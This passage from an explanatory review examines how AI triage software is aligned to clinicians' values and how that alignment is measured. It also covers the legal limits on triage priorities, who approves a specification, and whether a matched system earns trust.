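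The instruction helped three of the four models, and the voting helped them further. Neither had much effect on the fourth, Falcon. Utilitarianism and risk aversion were harder to instil than protocol focus and continuing care, but the evidence for individual attributes is limited. The dataset has 21 scenarios on utilitarianism and only three on protocol focus. Since each attribute counts equally in the average, one protocol focus scenario affects it as much as seven utilitarianism scenarios.

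Ravichandran and colleagues used the same scenarios in their ALIGN software to compare newer models. With the instruction alone, four models averaged between 66 and 75 per cent. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did no better (74 per cent) than Mistral, with 7 billion (75 per cent). The best score, 83 per cent, came from Kaleido, a model that rates whether an action supports or opposes a given value. But on fairness Kaleido scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

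An average can also hide a large gap between results on high and low targets. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, tested GPT-4o on an enlarged version of the dataset. When it answered without first working through the problem, it matched 88 per cent of high targets and 22 per cent of low ones. It mostly chose the option that expressed the attribute, whether or not the target called for it, but its average of 55 per cent could equally come from a system slightly better than chance on both kinds of target. Hu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean, which falls sharply when either figure is low. For 88 and 22 per cent, it is 35 per cent.

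Chen and colleagues got better results by having the model list the features of each option, weight them by their relevance to the target, discard the irrelevant ones and add up the rest. With this method, GPT-4o matched 90.5 per cent of high targets and 68 per cent of low ones.

They also report frequent alignment errors in the original 62 scenarios, which they revised and expanded to 200. The author of each original scenario had decided which option expressed the attribute, and at least one other researcher had reviewed the decision. Some of the mistakes attributed to the models in earlier tests may therefore have been due to errors in the scenarios.

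### Scoring the options and choosing the nearest

When a language model both judges the options and chooses between them, its own leanings can affect the choice. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two tasks with a method called comparative regression.

1. For each attribute, the model receives a definition, the scenario, all the options, and five similar scenarios with scores already filled in.
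2. It writes a reason and then scores how strongly each option expresses the attribute. The researchers can repeat this several times and average the scores.
3. A program calculates the distance between each option's scores and the target.
4. The program selects the option with the smallest distance.

With scores a₁, a₂ and so on for an option, and target values t₁, t₂ and so on, the distance is:

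distance = √[(a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + …]

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.9 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. Treating patient X first scores 1.0 and 0.8 on these attributes, and treating patient Y first scores 0.4 and 0.1. X's distance from the profile is 0.61 and Y's is 0.51, so the program selects Y, the closer match. But this formula weights both attributes equally. If the medic would mind a mismatch on merit twice as much, the squared difference on merit should count double. The distances then become 0.62 and 0.71, and the program selects X. The profile records how strongly the medic leans on each attribute but not which attribute matters more when they conflict, so someone has to specify that too. Adams, Hu and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work.

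The method lets a reviewer see the scores behind a choice and correct any that look wrong. The scores don't depend on the target, so a hospital could switch from one clinician's profile to another's without running the model again. However, the method is slower because the model needs a separate and longer set of instructions for every attribute.

Adams, Hu and colleagues tested the method on two collections of chatbot answers, not on triage. One covered moral questions, using six attributes such as loyalty and care, and the other covered users' preferences, using five attributes such as helpfulness and length. Random choice would have been right about half the time.

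| Model and test | Instruction | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, moral questions | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 70B, moral questions | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3B, preferences | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 70B, preferences | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Regression scored highest in every comparison, but most of the scores are low. This may be partly because many options are nearly the same distance from the target, and the test counts a near miss as wrong. In the preference test, models that followed an instruction did no better than chance once the target covered all five attributes, while regression stayed above chance throughout. Kaleido performed best in the ALIGN triage test but was only marginally better than random here, so a high score in one field is weak evidence of performance in another.

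Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues applied regression to In the Moment's triage scenarios. They report that it raised the alignment score by an average of 31 per cent over a model given no target, although that model scored as well or better on a few targets.

### Reasoning from past cases

A case-based system compares a new decision with earlier ones whose attribute values it already has. Rauch, Addison and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, designed one for In the Moment. It simulates what might follow from each possible action, applies rules of thumb like those people use under time pressure, and estimates unobserved facts from similar episodes. The system adds these analyses to the case description, so it can match two decisions that carried similar risks even if the injuries were different.

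Suppose the system is considering whether to treat the soldier first, and the three most similar past decisions had affiliation values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If their similarity weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate for this action is:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.77

If the same calculation gives 0.2 for treating the enemy first and the target is 0.7, the system chooses to treat the soldier first. It can also show the medic the three cases behind the estimate. The estimate is only as good as the collection of cases, because the system uses the three nearest ones even when none of them resembles the patient.

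Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, compared a case-based system with language models on a task outside medicine, choosing a health insurance plan for each of three invented customers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The case-based system learned from 5,000 questions, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 received a description of the customer and used the weighted vote. Each system then answered 1,000 new questions for each customer.

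The case-based system and GPT-4 each chose correctly 89.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 89.5 per cent. The language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme customers and weaker for the moderate one. If GPT-4 had made no mistakes on the extremes, its overall score would mean about 68 per cent for the moderate customer. The case-based system did better than the language models for the moderate customer and, since its overall score was similar, worse for the extremes.

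Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate tolerance for risk is hard to describe without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. A case-based system takes the tolerance as a number, so it can use 0.5 or 0.6 equally easily. The voting may have made the problem worse, because the moderate customer's negative votes came from the instructions for the cautious and bold customers. Whenever the best plan for the moderate customer was also best for one of the others, those votes counted against the right answer.

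A neural network trained on the four attribute combinations in an earlier dataset determined which plan each customer should prefer, so no real customers took part. Both approaches can evidently recover a fairly regular pattern, but real people's choices are less regular.

### Models without a specification, and what training changes

A language model that is given no stated values to follow still favours some patients over others. Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models the kidney dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. When these features conflicted, people generally put youth ahead of light drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker, and both DeepSeek models always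 favoured the younger patient. People were more flexible, and some would choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

The models also treated patients' families differently. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. In dilemmas that had divided people, most models consistently chose a patient whom most people had not chosen. They gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

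A model that agrees with the majority can still misrepresent the public. In one set of 14 dilemmas, 17.3 per cent of people's answers favoured the less popular patient, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of the models' answers. If every hospital used one such model, patients favoured by a sizeable minority of people would almost never get a kidney. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, which adds to the problem. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed, and the models still rarely chose them.

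The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the desired answers. They used 30 choices from each of 132 people for training and tested the models on another ten choices from each person.

| Model | Before, no coin | After, no coin | Before, coin allowed | After, coin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
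| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |

None of these models could reach 100 per cent, because a model trained on a group can't match both answers when two people answer the same question differently. A decision tree, a simple model that predicts each choice from a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, is a better benchmark than 100 per cent. Trained on the same choices, it scored 77.6 per cent without the coin and 64.4 per cent with it, about as well as the best language model. If the patients' features are already in a table, a designer has little reason to prefer the language model, since anyone can read the questions in a small tree.

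Fine-tuning taught the models to flip coins, but not in which cases to do it. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip. A hospital that checked only the overall rate of coin flips would see an improvement and miss these errors.

### One number or a whole distribution

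Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues use an alignment score equal to one minus the gap between the system's average attribute value and the target, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is easy to understand and to track over time, but many different patterns of behaviour have the same average. For example, a medic who always chooses options with an affiliation value of 0.5 has the same average as one who chooses options with a value of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Software that copied either medic would get a perfect score for matching the other.

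A rule that always takes the option nearest the target can also miss the target on average, which lowers the score. Suppose the target is 0.5 and every question offers the same two options, the soldier with a value of 1.0 and the enemy with 0.1. The enemy is slightly nearer, so the software chooses him every time. Its average is 0.1 and its alignment score is 0.6. To match the target on average, it would have to choose the soldier in 44 per cent of cases.

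Cohn and colleagues instead represent each attribute as a probability distribution, which records both a person's usual choice and how much it varies. They compare the person's distribution with the software's by Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is the average of them, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Each sum runs over the possible choices. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

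Suppose a medic treats the soldier first in 80 per cent of cases and the software does so in 50 per cent. The distributions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), so their average, M, is (0.65, 0.35).

medic: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.078

software: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) = 0.068

The divergence is the average of these, 0.073. That looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, although the two would treat the soldier at very different rates. If the medic always chose the soldier, the gap between the rates would grow from 30 to 50 percentage points, but the divergence would more than quadruple, to 0.311. Anyone who reports a divergence should therefore also give the underlying frequencies. The measure does distinguish the two medics with the same average, whose divergence is 1 because their distributions have no value in common.

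Distributions require more data. From preliminary analyses, Cohn and colleagues estimated that they would need 30 to 50 questions for each person in each scenario. The reason is sampling error. If a medic's true rate of choosing the soldier is 50 per cent, ten questions leave a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way, and 40 questions leave about 15. Few medics will answer 40 questions about every attribute, so Cohn and colleagues asked fewer and smoothed the answers with kernel density estimates, which replace each answer with a small hump and add up the humps. The smoothed curve is convenient for comparisons, but it adds no information to the answers.

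Software can match the distribution of a person's choices exactly and still disagree with that person about every patient. Suppose the injuries are equally serious in five cases out of ten, and a medic favours his own unit only in those five. The software favours it only in the other five. The divergence between their distributions is zero, yet they disagree on all ten cases. Evaluators therefore also need to compare the choices case by case.

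### Agreement with the expert, and consistency

A useful system should agree with its target and also give the same answer when someone repeats the question. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, combines the two in an Alignment Compliance Index, which measures how much an attempt at alignment changed a model:

index = (C after − C before) + λ (P after − P before)

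C is the model's agreement with the expert, and P is the agreement between repeated runs of the model. Kohane measured both with kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and set λ to 1 to weight them equally.

The task was to decide which of two invented patients should get tomorrow's only open appointment in a primary care clinic. Kohane, a physician, gave the expert answers for 200 pairs. He then showed each model 100 of his other decisions and asked it to generalise from them. In a separate test, he told the models to choose whichever patient would gain more quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life.

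| Model and method | Agreement with the expert | Agreement between runs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, examples | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced, examples | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examples | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o, life-years rule | 0.17 → 0.09 | −0.14 → 1.00 | 1.07 |

The examples helped GPT-4o and made the other two models worse. But GPT-4o's highest index, 1.07, came from a test in which its agreement with the expert fell by half. The rule made it answer identically every time, and this gain in consistency raised the index more than the loss of agreement lowered it. A hospital that chose a system by this index could get one that reliably makes the wrong choice. The hospital should look at agreement and consistency separately, and value consistency only once agreement is high enough.

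The life-years test is also a questionable measure of alignment, because Kohane gave the models one rule and scored them against a clinician who used another. He points out that waiting one more day for an appointment hardly changes anyone's life expectancy, so the rule was a poor fit for the decision.

Kohane made a different change in a smaller test with clearly separated groups of patients. Under the original standard, GPT-4o's agreement with the expert rose from 0.60 to 0.83 after it saw examples. When he changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain came first, agreement fell from 0.25 before the examples to 0.17 after them.

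These results come from one clinician, three runs of each model, and chatbots as they were in July 2024. Kohane says they can't support a ranking of the models for triage. They are still a good reason to repeat the whole test whenever a hospital changes its priorities, since a model that followed the old priorities may not follow the new ones.

### The programme's own results

The programme's evaluation team reports, in slides by McVay and colleagues, that software with a target matched it significantly better than the same kind of software without one on each of the four attributes in the team's set. The software with a target also did better on several combinations of two attributes, for which the team made up the targets, and on all four attributes together, for which it used the profiles of real participants. The advantage appeared with different language models, including Mistral and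 DeepSeek.

The four-attribute result is the most relevant to practice, because real medics bring all their leanings to a case at once. It also partly answers the worry raised by the chatbot tests, where following an instruction became harder as attributes were added. But beating software with no target shows only that the target makes a difference, and a medic would also want to know how close the match is. A more demanding test would compare the software with another medic from the same unit. If that medic matched the profile just as well, the personal target would add little. McVay and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the difference between the aligned and unaligned software was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores.

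The team also checked whether people's answers to written questions predict what they do. Participants carried out triage in virtual reality, where they could move around and had no list of options. Their profiles predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they chose to evacuate, how they tagged casualties and how they reacted to a threat. This supports the profiles as descriptions of people, but it doesn't test the software, which would also have to go from choosing among written options to acting in an open scene.

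All of this comes from the people running the programme, and slides leave out much of what a reader needs to check a result. A test by an outside group, with new scenarios and its own participants, could settle more than another internal test.

### What a high score can hide

A system can match its target for the wrong reason, as the software did when it treated the thief because he arrived earlier. Software that ranks patients by injury might choose the soldier at the remote base over the enemy because of the soldier's internal injuries, and an evaluator would record a match with a high affiliation target. If the evaluator swaps the two patients' injuries and the software then chooses the enemy, its choice was based on injury, not affiliation.

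Asking the software for its reasons is less reliable. After the appointment test, Kohane asked the models which ethical principles they had used, and all three cited giving priority to the worst-off. But when the choice was between a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, GPT-4o and Claude used this principle to justify seeing the cancer patient first, while Gemini used it to justify seeing the Alzheimer's patient first. In the voting method, the explanation is only loosely connected to the decision, because ten answers determine the result but the user sees the reasoning from only one, chosen at random from those that picked the winning option.

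Evaluators also can't test every situation. If each of four attributes could be low, medium or high, there would be 81 possible profiles, and each would need scenarios in which its attributes conflict. Many things that matter to a medic, such as whether a patient is a child, aren't in the profile, so the model's built-in tendencies will determine those decisions. Keeping whole types of scenario out of development and using them only for testing would partly help. If a system was developed using only cases with two patients, evaluators could test it with five patients and fewer supplies.

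Finally, an alignment score measures how closely a system matches its target, not whether the target is acceptable. In the remote base scenario, the rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and others neutrally. A system that perfectly matched a medic with an affiliation score of 100 would break these rules by favouring its own side whenever it could, and its alignment score would rise each time it did.

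## Legal limits, approval and revision

The medic at the remote base may sincerely believe that his own unit should come first, but neither he nor software built to match him can lawfully act on that belief. Designers should check a proposed specification against the law before they ask anyone to choose weights, because an unlawful priority remains unlawful even if a vote or profile supports it.

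### Priority among the wounded

The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick soldiers on land. Under Article 12, each side must care for the wounded in its power without adverse distinction based on nationality, race, religion or similar criteria, and only urgent medical reasons justify treating one of them before another. In conflicts that are not between states, Article 3 requires, at a minimum, that the wounded and sick "shall be collected and cared for" (Centre for International Law, *1949 Geneva Convention I*, 1949).

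Two of the In the Moment attributes, affiliation focus and merit focus, conflict with Article 12 when they change who gets treated first. At its highest setting, a system that favours the medic's own unit would treat a comrade with a broken wrist before an enemy who is bleeding to death. It would also break the rule if it used unit membership to choose between two soldiers on the same side, since that is not a medical reason. Researchers can still measure these leanings in medics, and an army may want to know who has them, but the legal problem arises when someone sets them as targets in working software.

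To keep affiliation from affecting triage, the designer has to remove it from the distance calculation altogether. If the affiliation target were set to zero instead, a program that picks the option nearest the target would favour the enemy whatever the injuries, because treating the enemy scores lower on affiliation than treating the soldier. Even with affiliation removed, a language model may pick up a patient's side from a uniform or a name. Testers should swap the two patients' sides, leave the injuries unchanged, and check that the same injury gets priority both times.

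Article 12 still leaves some choices open. Clinicians can disagree on medical grounds about whether the most urgent patient is the one nearest death or the one whom an hour's delay would harm most. A younger soldier's extra decades of life and a commander's wish to get lightly wounded troops back to the fighting are much harder to call urgent medical reasons.

### Disability, race and age in US law

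Disability was the main legal issue in American triage plans during the COVID-19 pandemic. The civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed complaints against several states in 2020. Alabama withdrew a plan that had allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to some people with intellectual disabilities. Tennessee removed blanket exclusions, and Utah dropped long-term life expectancy as a criterion. Both states agreed to adjust organ-failure scores where a lasting disability would distort them, and to let patients keep ventilators they had brought from home. The states settled voluntarily, so no court ruled on the office's interpretation of the law.

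These settlements make it risky for an American hospital to maximize years of life, because many disabilities shorten life. Maximizing quality-adjusted years is riskier still. A 2024 HHS rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbade hospitals to refuse treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less, and a quality score that gives less weight to years lived with a disability comes close to assuming the same thing. HHS has since revisited the rule, but its proposed change in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* concerns gender dysphoria, not triage.

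A second 2024 rule deals with software directly. It applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) prohibits hospitals from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability "through the use of patient care decision support tools". The definition includes any "automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions, so the rule also covers algorithms on paper. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm's summary, gives triage flowcharts as an example. McDermott Will & Emery, another law firm, notes in *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* that the rule does not cover software for scheduling or staffing.

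The rule also requires hospitals to make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. HHS explained in a letter on artificial intelligence that the rule does not prescribe how to do this. A search for racial inputs would have missed the best-known case of racial bias in the field, because the care-management algorithm that predicted spending did not use race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but hospitals have to examine its results to discover the problem.

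Age is also on the list, which affects any designer who wants to follow Persad and colleagues in giving priority to the young. Section 1557 draws on the Age Discrimination Act, which has exceptions, and the hospital would need legal advice on whether its rule fits one.

The law's protections have since changed twice. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) list of affected provisions does not include the section on decision support tools. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

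The second change matters more for algorithms, because their designers rarely intend to harm anyone. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and some of its enforcement mechanisms, and HHS's announcement did not explain how the change affects software. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, so a hospital might decide it is safer not to measure them. That would be bad for patients and hard to reconcile with the hospital's duty to look for risky tools.

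HHS also removed a provision that had allowed programmes to give special consideration to race to reach groups they served badly. A reserve defined by race is therefore harder to defend legally than California's vaccine reserve, which was based on a district's living conditions. For the same reason, a designer who changes the label from spending to chronic illness should justify the change by showing that it identifies ill people more accurately, not by citing the racial make-up of the group it selects.

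It is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce the software rule. Hospitals have had to comply with the two duties since May 2025. Shortly before then, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* attributed the uncertainty about enforcement to changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance.

### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

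The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and use a triage system more than the values they put into it. Its Annex III list of high-risk uses includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching emergency services, or triage emergency patients. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt, so the law of war still governs battlefield triage.

Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Hospitals must assign competent staff to that oversight and monitor how the system performs. Public hospitals must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A patient seriously affected by a decision can ask the hospital to explain clearly what part the system played.

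These duties were originally due in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including emergency triage. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which can include medical devices. None of the duties fixes a cost ratio, so a hospital could meet them all with a ratio of 3 or of 30.

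### Who approves a specification

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to cover. They assumed that reasonable people would keep disagreeing about priorities, and asked what an institution has to do for its decisions to be legitimate even to those who lose. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions: publicity, relevance, appeal and enforcement.

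Publicity means that anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it. For an allocation algorithm, this includes the outcome it predicts, the weights or cost ratio, and the argument for choosing them. Patients also need this information in a form they can use. The officials who told Sarah Meredith that she wouldn't understand the liver score did not meet this condition.

The reasons must also be relevant, meaning that fair-minded people would accept that they bear on how to meet health needs with limited resources. Someone who wants to treat the sickest first can accept that saving more years of life is a relevant aim, even if they think it is the wrong one. The liver score's five-year limit fails this condition if the only reason for it is the available data. The hospital should be able to give a relevant reason for every factor that affects the decision, which becomes difficult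 if a model selected the factors automatically.

Patients need to be able to appeal both when the software has the wrong facts about them and when they object to the rule itself. In an emergency department, factual errors can't wait for a committee, so a nurse has to be able to recheck the case at once and overrule the software. A committee can take weeks to review an objection to the rule. If nurses keep overruling the software for the same reason, the rule probably needs changing.

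Enforcement requires somebody with the power to make the institution meet the other three conditions. For a hospital, this could be a regulator or an outside committee that can read the software's logs and order the hospital to switch it off. An internal ethics group that reports to the software's owner would be too weak.

The four conditions don't define who counts as fair-minded, and a hospital could fill its committee with people who already agree. They also permit rules that many people would think mistaken. Still, they suggest a sensible division of labour. The hospital's board should approve the specification, because it is accountable for both the patients who come in and those who wait. Clinicians, patients and lawyers should advise the board. The supplier should not choose the ratio, because patients cannot hold it to account for the hospital's priorities. For a national organ scheme,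 a public body must approve the specification after open consultation, roughly as OPTN did with the lung weights. An army's medical command can approve a system for its medics, within the limits of Article 12.

### Whether the software has to be explainable

A patient will struggle to appeal if nobody can tell her why she ranked low. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that procedural fairness requires explainable software when the resource is scarce. Its main example is neural networks that match donated livers to patients. These networks can predict results more accurately than simpler models, but they don't show how much each input counted. Even if a designer leaves out a patient's occupation and address, the network may infer them from a combination of clinical facts. The hospital could not then show a rejected patient that her address had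 played no part, or trace who was responsible if it had.

They are replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who thinks accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without fully understanding how they work, because experience and testing showed that they did. Demanding explanations from software could make it less accurate, which would harm patients. London's comparison is persuasive for diagnosis but weaker for allocation because, unlike prescribing lithium, giving a liver to one patient denies it to another, who has a claim to know why.

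The public seems closer to London. Rueda and colleagues cite a study by Nussberger and colleagues in which people gave up interpretability for accuracy when software allocated scarce treatments. They also cite citizens' juries in which most members made the same choice for kidney transplants, though not for criminal justice. The participants were judging a policy, and people might feel differently after being refused treatment themselves.

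Rueda and colleagues do not reject opaque software outright. If nobody can explain the model, they want the institution to explain why it adopted the model, what ethical considerations went into its design, and which criteria guide the allocation. They also insist that a prediction is not yet a decision. One could therefore reply that publishing the decision rule and the reasons for it may be enough, because the opaque model only has to supply the probability, and the cost ratio and threshold are simple arithmetic. The hospital can tell a patient that it estimated her risk at 6 per cent, that it calls in people whose risk is above 9.1 per cent, and why it chose that threshold.

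For most emergency departments this reply is good enough, provided that the hospital also tests the predictions and lets patients correct the facts it holds about them. Publishing a rule does not reveal wrong predictions. Testers can look for them by changing one fact about a patient, such as the cancer diagnosis in the UK's liver model, and checking how the prediction changes. This works even if the model is opaque.

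Rueda and colleagues think opacity matters less if everyone eventually gets the resource and the software only sets the order. That may be true of a waiting list where nobody is in danger. In an emergency department, the order can determine who lives, so the hospital should treat a long wait as a possible refusal of care.

### The specification document

A hospital can record everything the board approves in one or two pages. Some of this may come from the supplier's model card, which describes how a developer built and tested its software. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* compares model cards to nutrition labels. In December 2025 HHS proposed to stop requiring them for certified clinical software. Pechette (2026), in *HTI-5*, calls the proposal one of the largest rollbacks of federal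 health IT rules in recent years. Without the cards, hospitals would have to ask suppliers for the test results. Model cards don't cover a hospital's priorities, so the hospital needs its own document whether or not the cards are required.

The example below is for an invented emergency department whose online service advises people on whether to come in.

| Entry | What the hospital has written |
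|---|---|
| Decision covered | Whether to tell someone to come to the emergency department now. A nurse can overrule the software in either direction |
| Alignment target | The priorities that the hospital board adopted on 1 September 2026 |
| Predicted outcome | Needing treatment within 24 hours that only a hospital can give, according to two doctors who did not see the original advice |
| Cost ratio | One missed emergency counts as 10 needless visits, so the threshold is a true risk of 9.1%. The current software reports about half the true risk, so its setting is 4.5% |
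| When the department is full | Highest risk first. A nurse phones everyone else above the threshold within 30 minutes |
| Excluded factors | Race, nationality, insurance, ability to pay and past conduct. Age, sex and disability may affect the predicted medical risk but not the value of a patient's life |
| People consulted | 60 residents, 40 recent patients and 25 clinicians, twice, a month apart. Their median ratios were 12, 15 and 8. The board chose 10 because higher ratios made patients already in the department wait too long |
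| Tests | On 600 past cases, including 120 emergencies, the software missed 8 emergencies and called in 130 people needlessly. The old telephone protocol missed 15 and called in 96. There were too few patients with kidney disease to judge its accuracy for them |
| Appeals | Anyone can speak to a nurse at once. A committee with outside members answers objections to the rule within 30 days |
| Owner | The medical director, by name |
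| Next review | 1 September 2027, or sooner if one of the listed triggers occurs |

Whether the test results justify the software depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. If it is 10 times as bad, the weighted error total is 15 × 10 + 96 = 246 under the old telephone protocol and 8 × 10 + 130 = 210 under the software. The software is better only if the ratio is above about 4.9, so a board that thought the ratio was 4 should have kept the telephone protocol.

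Recording each group's median also helps a later board see that 10 was a compromise between people who disagreed, not a measurement. The board can use the entry on kidney disease to decide where to look first.

### When to revise, and the case of women on the US liver list

For two decades the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which predicts the risk of dying within three months. The original score used three blood measurements: creatinine, bilirubin and a clotting test called INR. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman whose kidneys work as badly as a man's tends to have lower creatinine. The score therefore underestimated her risk of dying. By 2008 researchers had reported that women on the waiting list were more likely than men to die or become too ill for a transplant.

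The creatinine part of the original formula is 9.57 × ln(creatinine). Suppose a man and a woman have equally poor kidney function and the same results on the other tests, but his creatinine is 2.0 milligrams per decilitre and hers is 1.6. His score is higher by 9.57 × ln(2.0/1.6), or about 2.1 points.

MELD 3.0, which OPTN began using in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women. It also includes albumin, a protein made by the liver, and lowers the ceiling on creatinine from 4 to 3 milligrams per decilitre. If both patients have normal albumin, the new creatinine multiplier is 11.14, so the man scores about 1.2 points higher (11.14 × ln(2.0/1.6) − 1.33). The remaining gap isn't necessarily an error, because the developers chose the extra points to fit the risk of death rather than to equalise scores for the same kidney function.

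In *MELD 3.0* (2021), Kim and colleagues found that their score ranked patients by risk slightly better than its predecessor, with a concordance (read like the area under the curve) of 0.869 compared with 0.862. Among patients who had died, a net 8.8 per cent moved into a higher band, where they would have had a better chance of a transplant, and women gained most. In a simulation of the waiting list, deaths fell by less than 1 per cent, from 7,850 to 7,788. These results come from past records and a simulation, and the blood type error in the lung simulations is a good reason to judge the change by women's transplants and deaths since 2023. The score also can't solve the problem that some donated livers are too large for smaller patients, who are more often women.

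The correction adds sex to the formula. Excluding sex in the name of equal treatment would have prevented this correction and kept women lower on the list. The hospital in the example instead lets sex affect the prediction but not the value it places on a life. Under the Section 1557 rule, a US hospital using a tool like this must identify sex as an input and try to reduce the risk of discrimination, which is compatible with using sex to correct a known error.

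About fifteen years passed between the early reports about women and the new score. A fixed review date might not have shortened the delay, since a committee can meet on time and still not look at results by sex. The specification should name events that force a review, such as a difference in missed emergencies between groups, a new version of the software, a change in the law, a lasting change in the number of places, or a rise in how often nurses overrule the advice. The owner should have the authority to suspend the system during the review.

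Some revisions don't need the board's approval. If an update makes the example hospital's software report true risks correctly, the owner should raise the software's setting from 4.5 to 9.1 per cent, because the hospital's values have not changed. Changing the ratio from 10 to 8 would be a new judgment about how bad a missed emergency is, so that change should go back to the board and the people it consulted.

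## Whether a shared specification justifies trust

Trusting a system is an attitude, distinct from the act of delegating to it. A medic working alone with five casualties may let software sort them even though she doesn't trust it. Another medic may trust the same software completely but still decide for himself because his orders require it. Neither trust nor delegation shows that the software is any good, so when a system shares its user's values, researchers can ask separately whether the user trusts it, whether she delegates to it, and whether she should.

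DARPA's In the Moment programme partly merges these questions because it treats trust as willingness to delegate. Turek presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust", and Cohn and colleagues use it as their measure of trustworthiness. If matching the user makes a system trustworthy by definition, no experiment could find a well-matched system that deserved no trust. The programme's experiments can still show whether people trust and delegate, because researchers ask participants about both directly.

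### SoarTech's trials

Cohn and colleagues, most of whom work for the company SoarTech, ran three studies within a year. In the first, ten people, some with medical training, answered 28 questions about triage. Their answers fell into distinguishable clusters, which suggested that people have measurable decision-making styles.

The team then tested the link between alignment and trust on 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. The study covered two attributes: how strongly someone prioritises saving the most lives, and how strongly they favour patients who will function well afterwards. Participants worked through scenarios in text and in virtual reality. They also looked at decisions made by anonymous decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they would be to delegate to it. Alignment did not significantly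 predict trust for either attribute.

Cohn and colleagues attribute the lack of a correlation to the measurements. About 12 questions per attribute gave only a rough profile, the software had been given too few kinds of situation, and participants often found the scenarios unclear. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. If each of the 32 people had given a single rating, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. Repeated ratings probably lowered that threshold, but the result is still weak evidence that no relationship exists.

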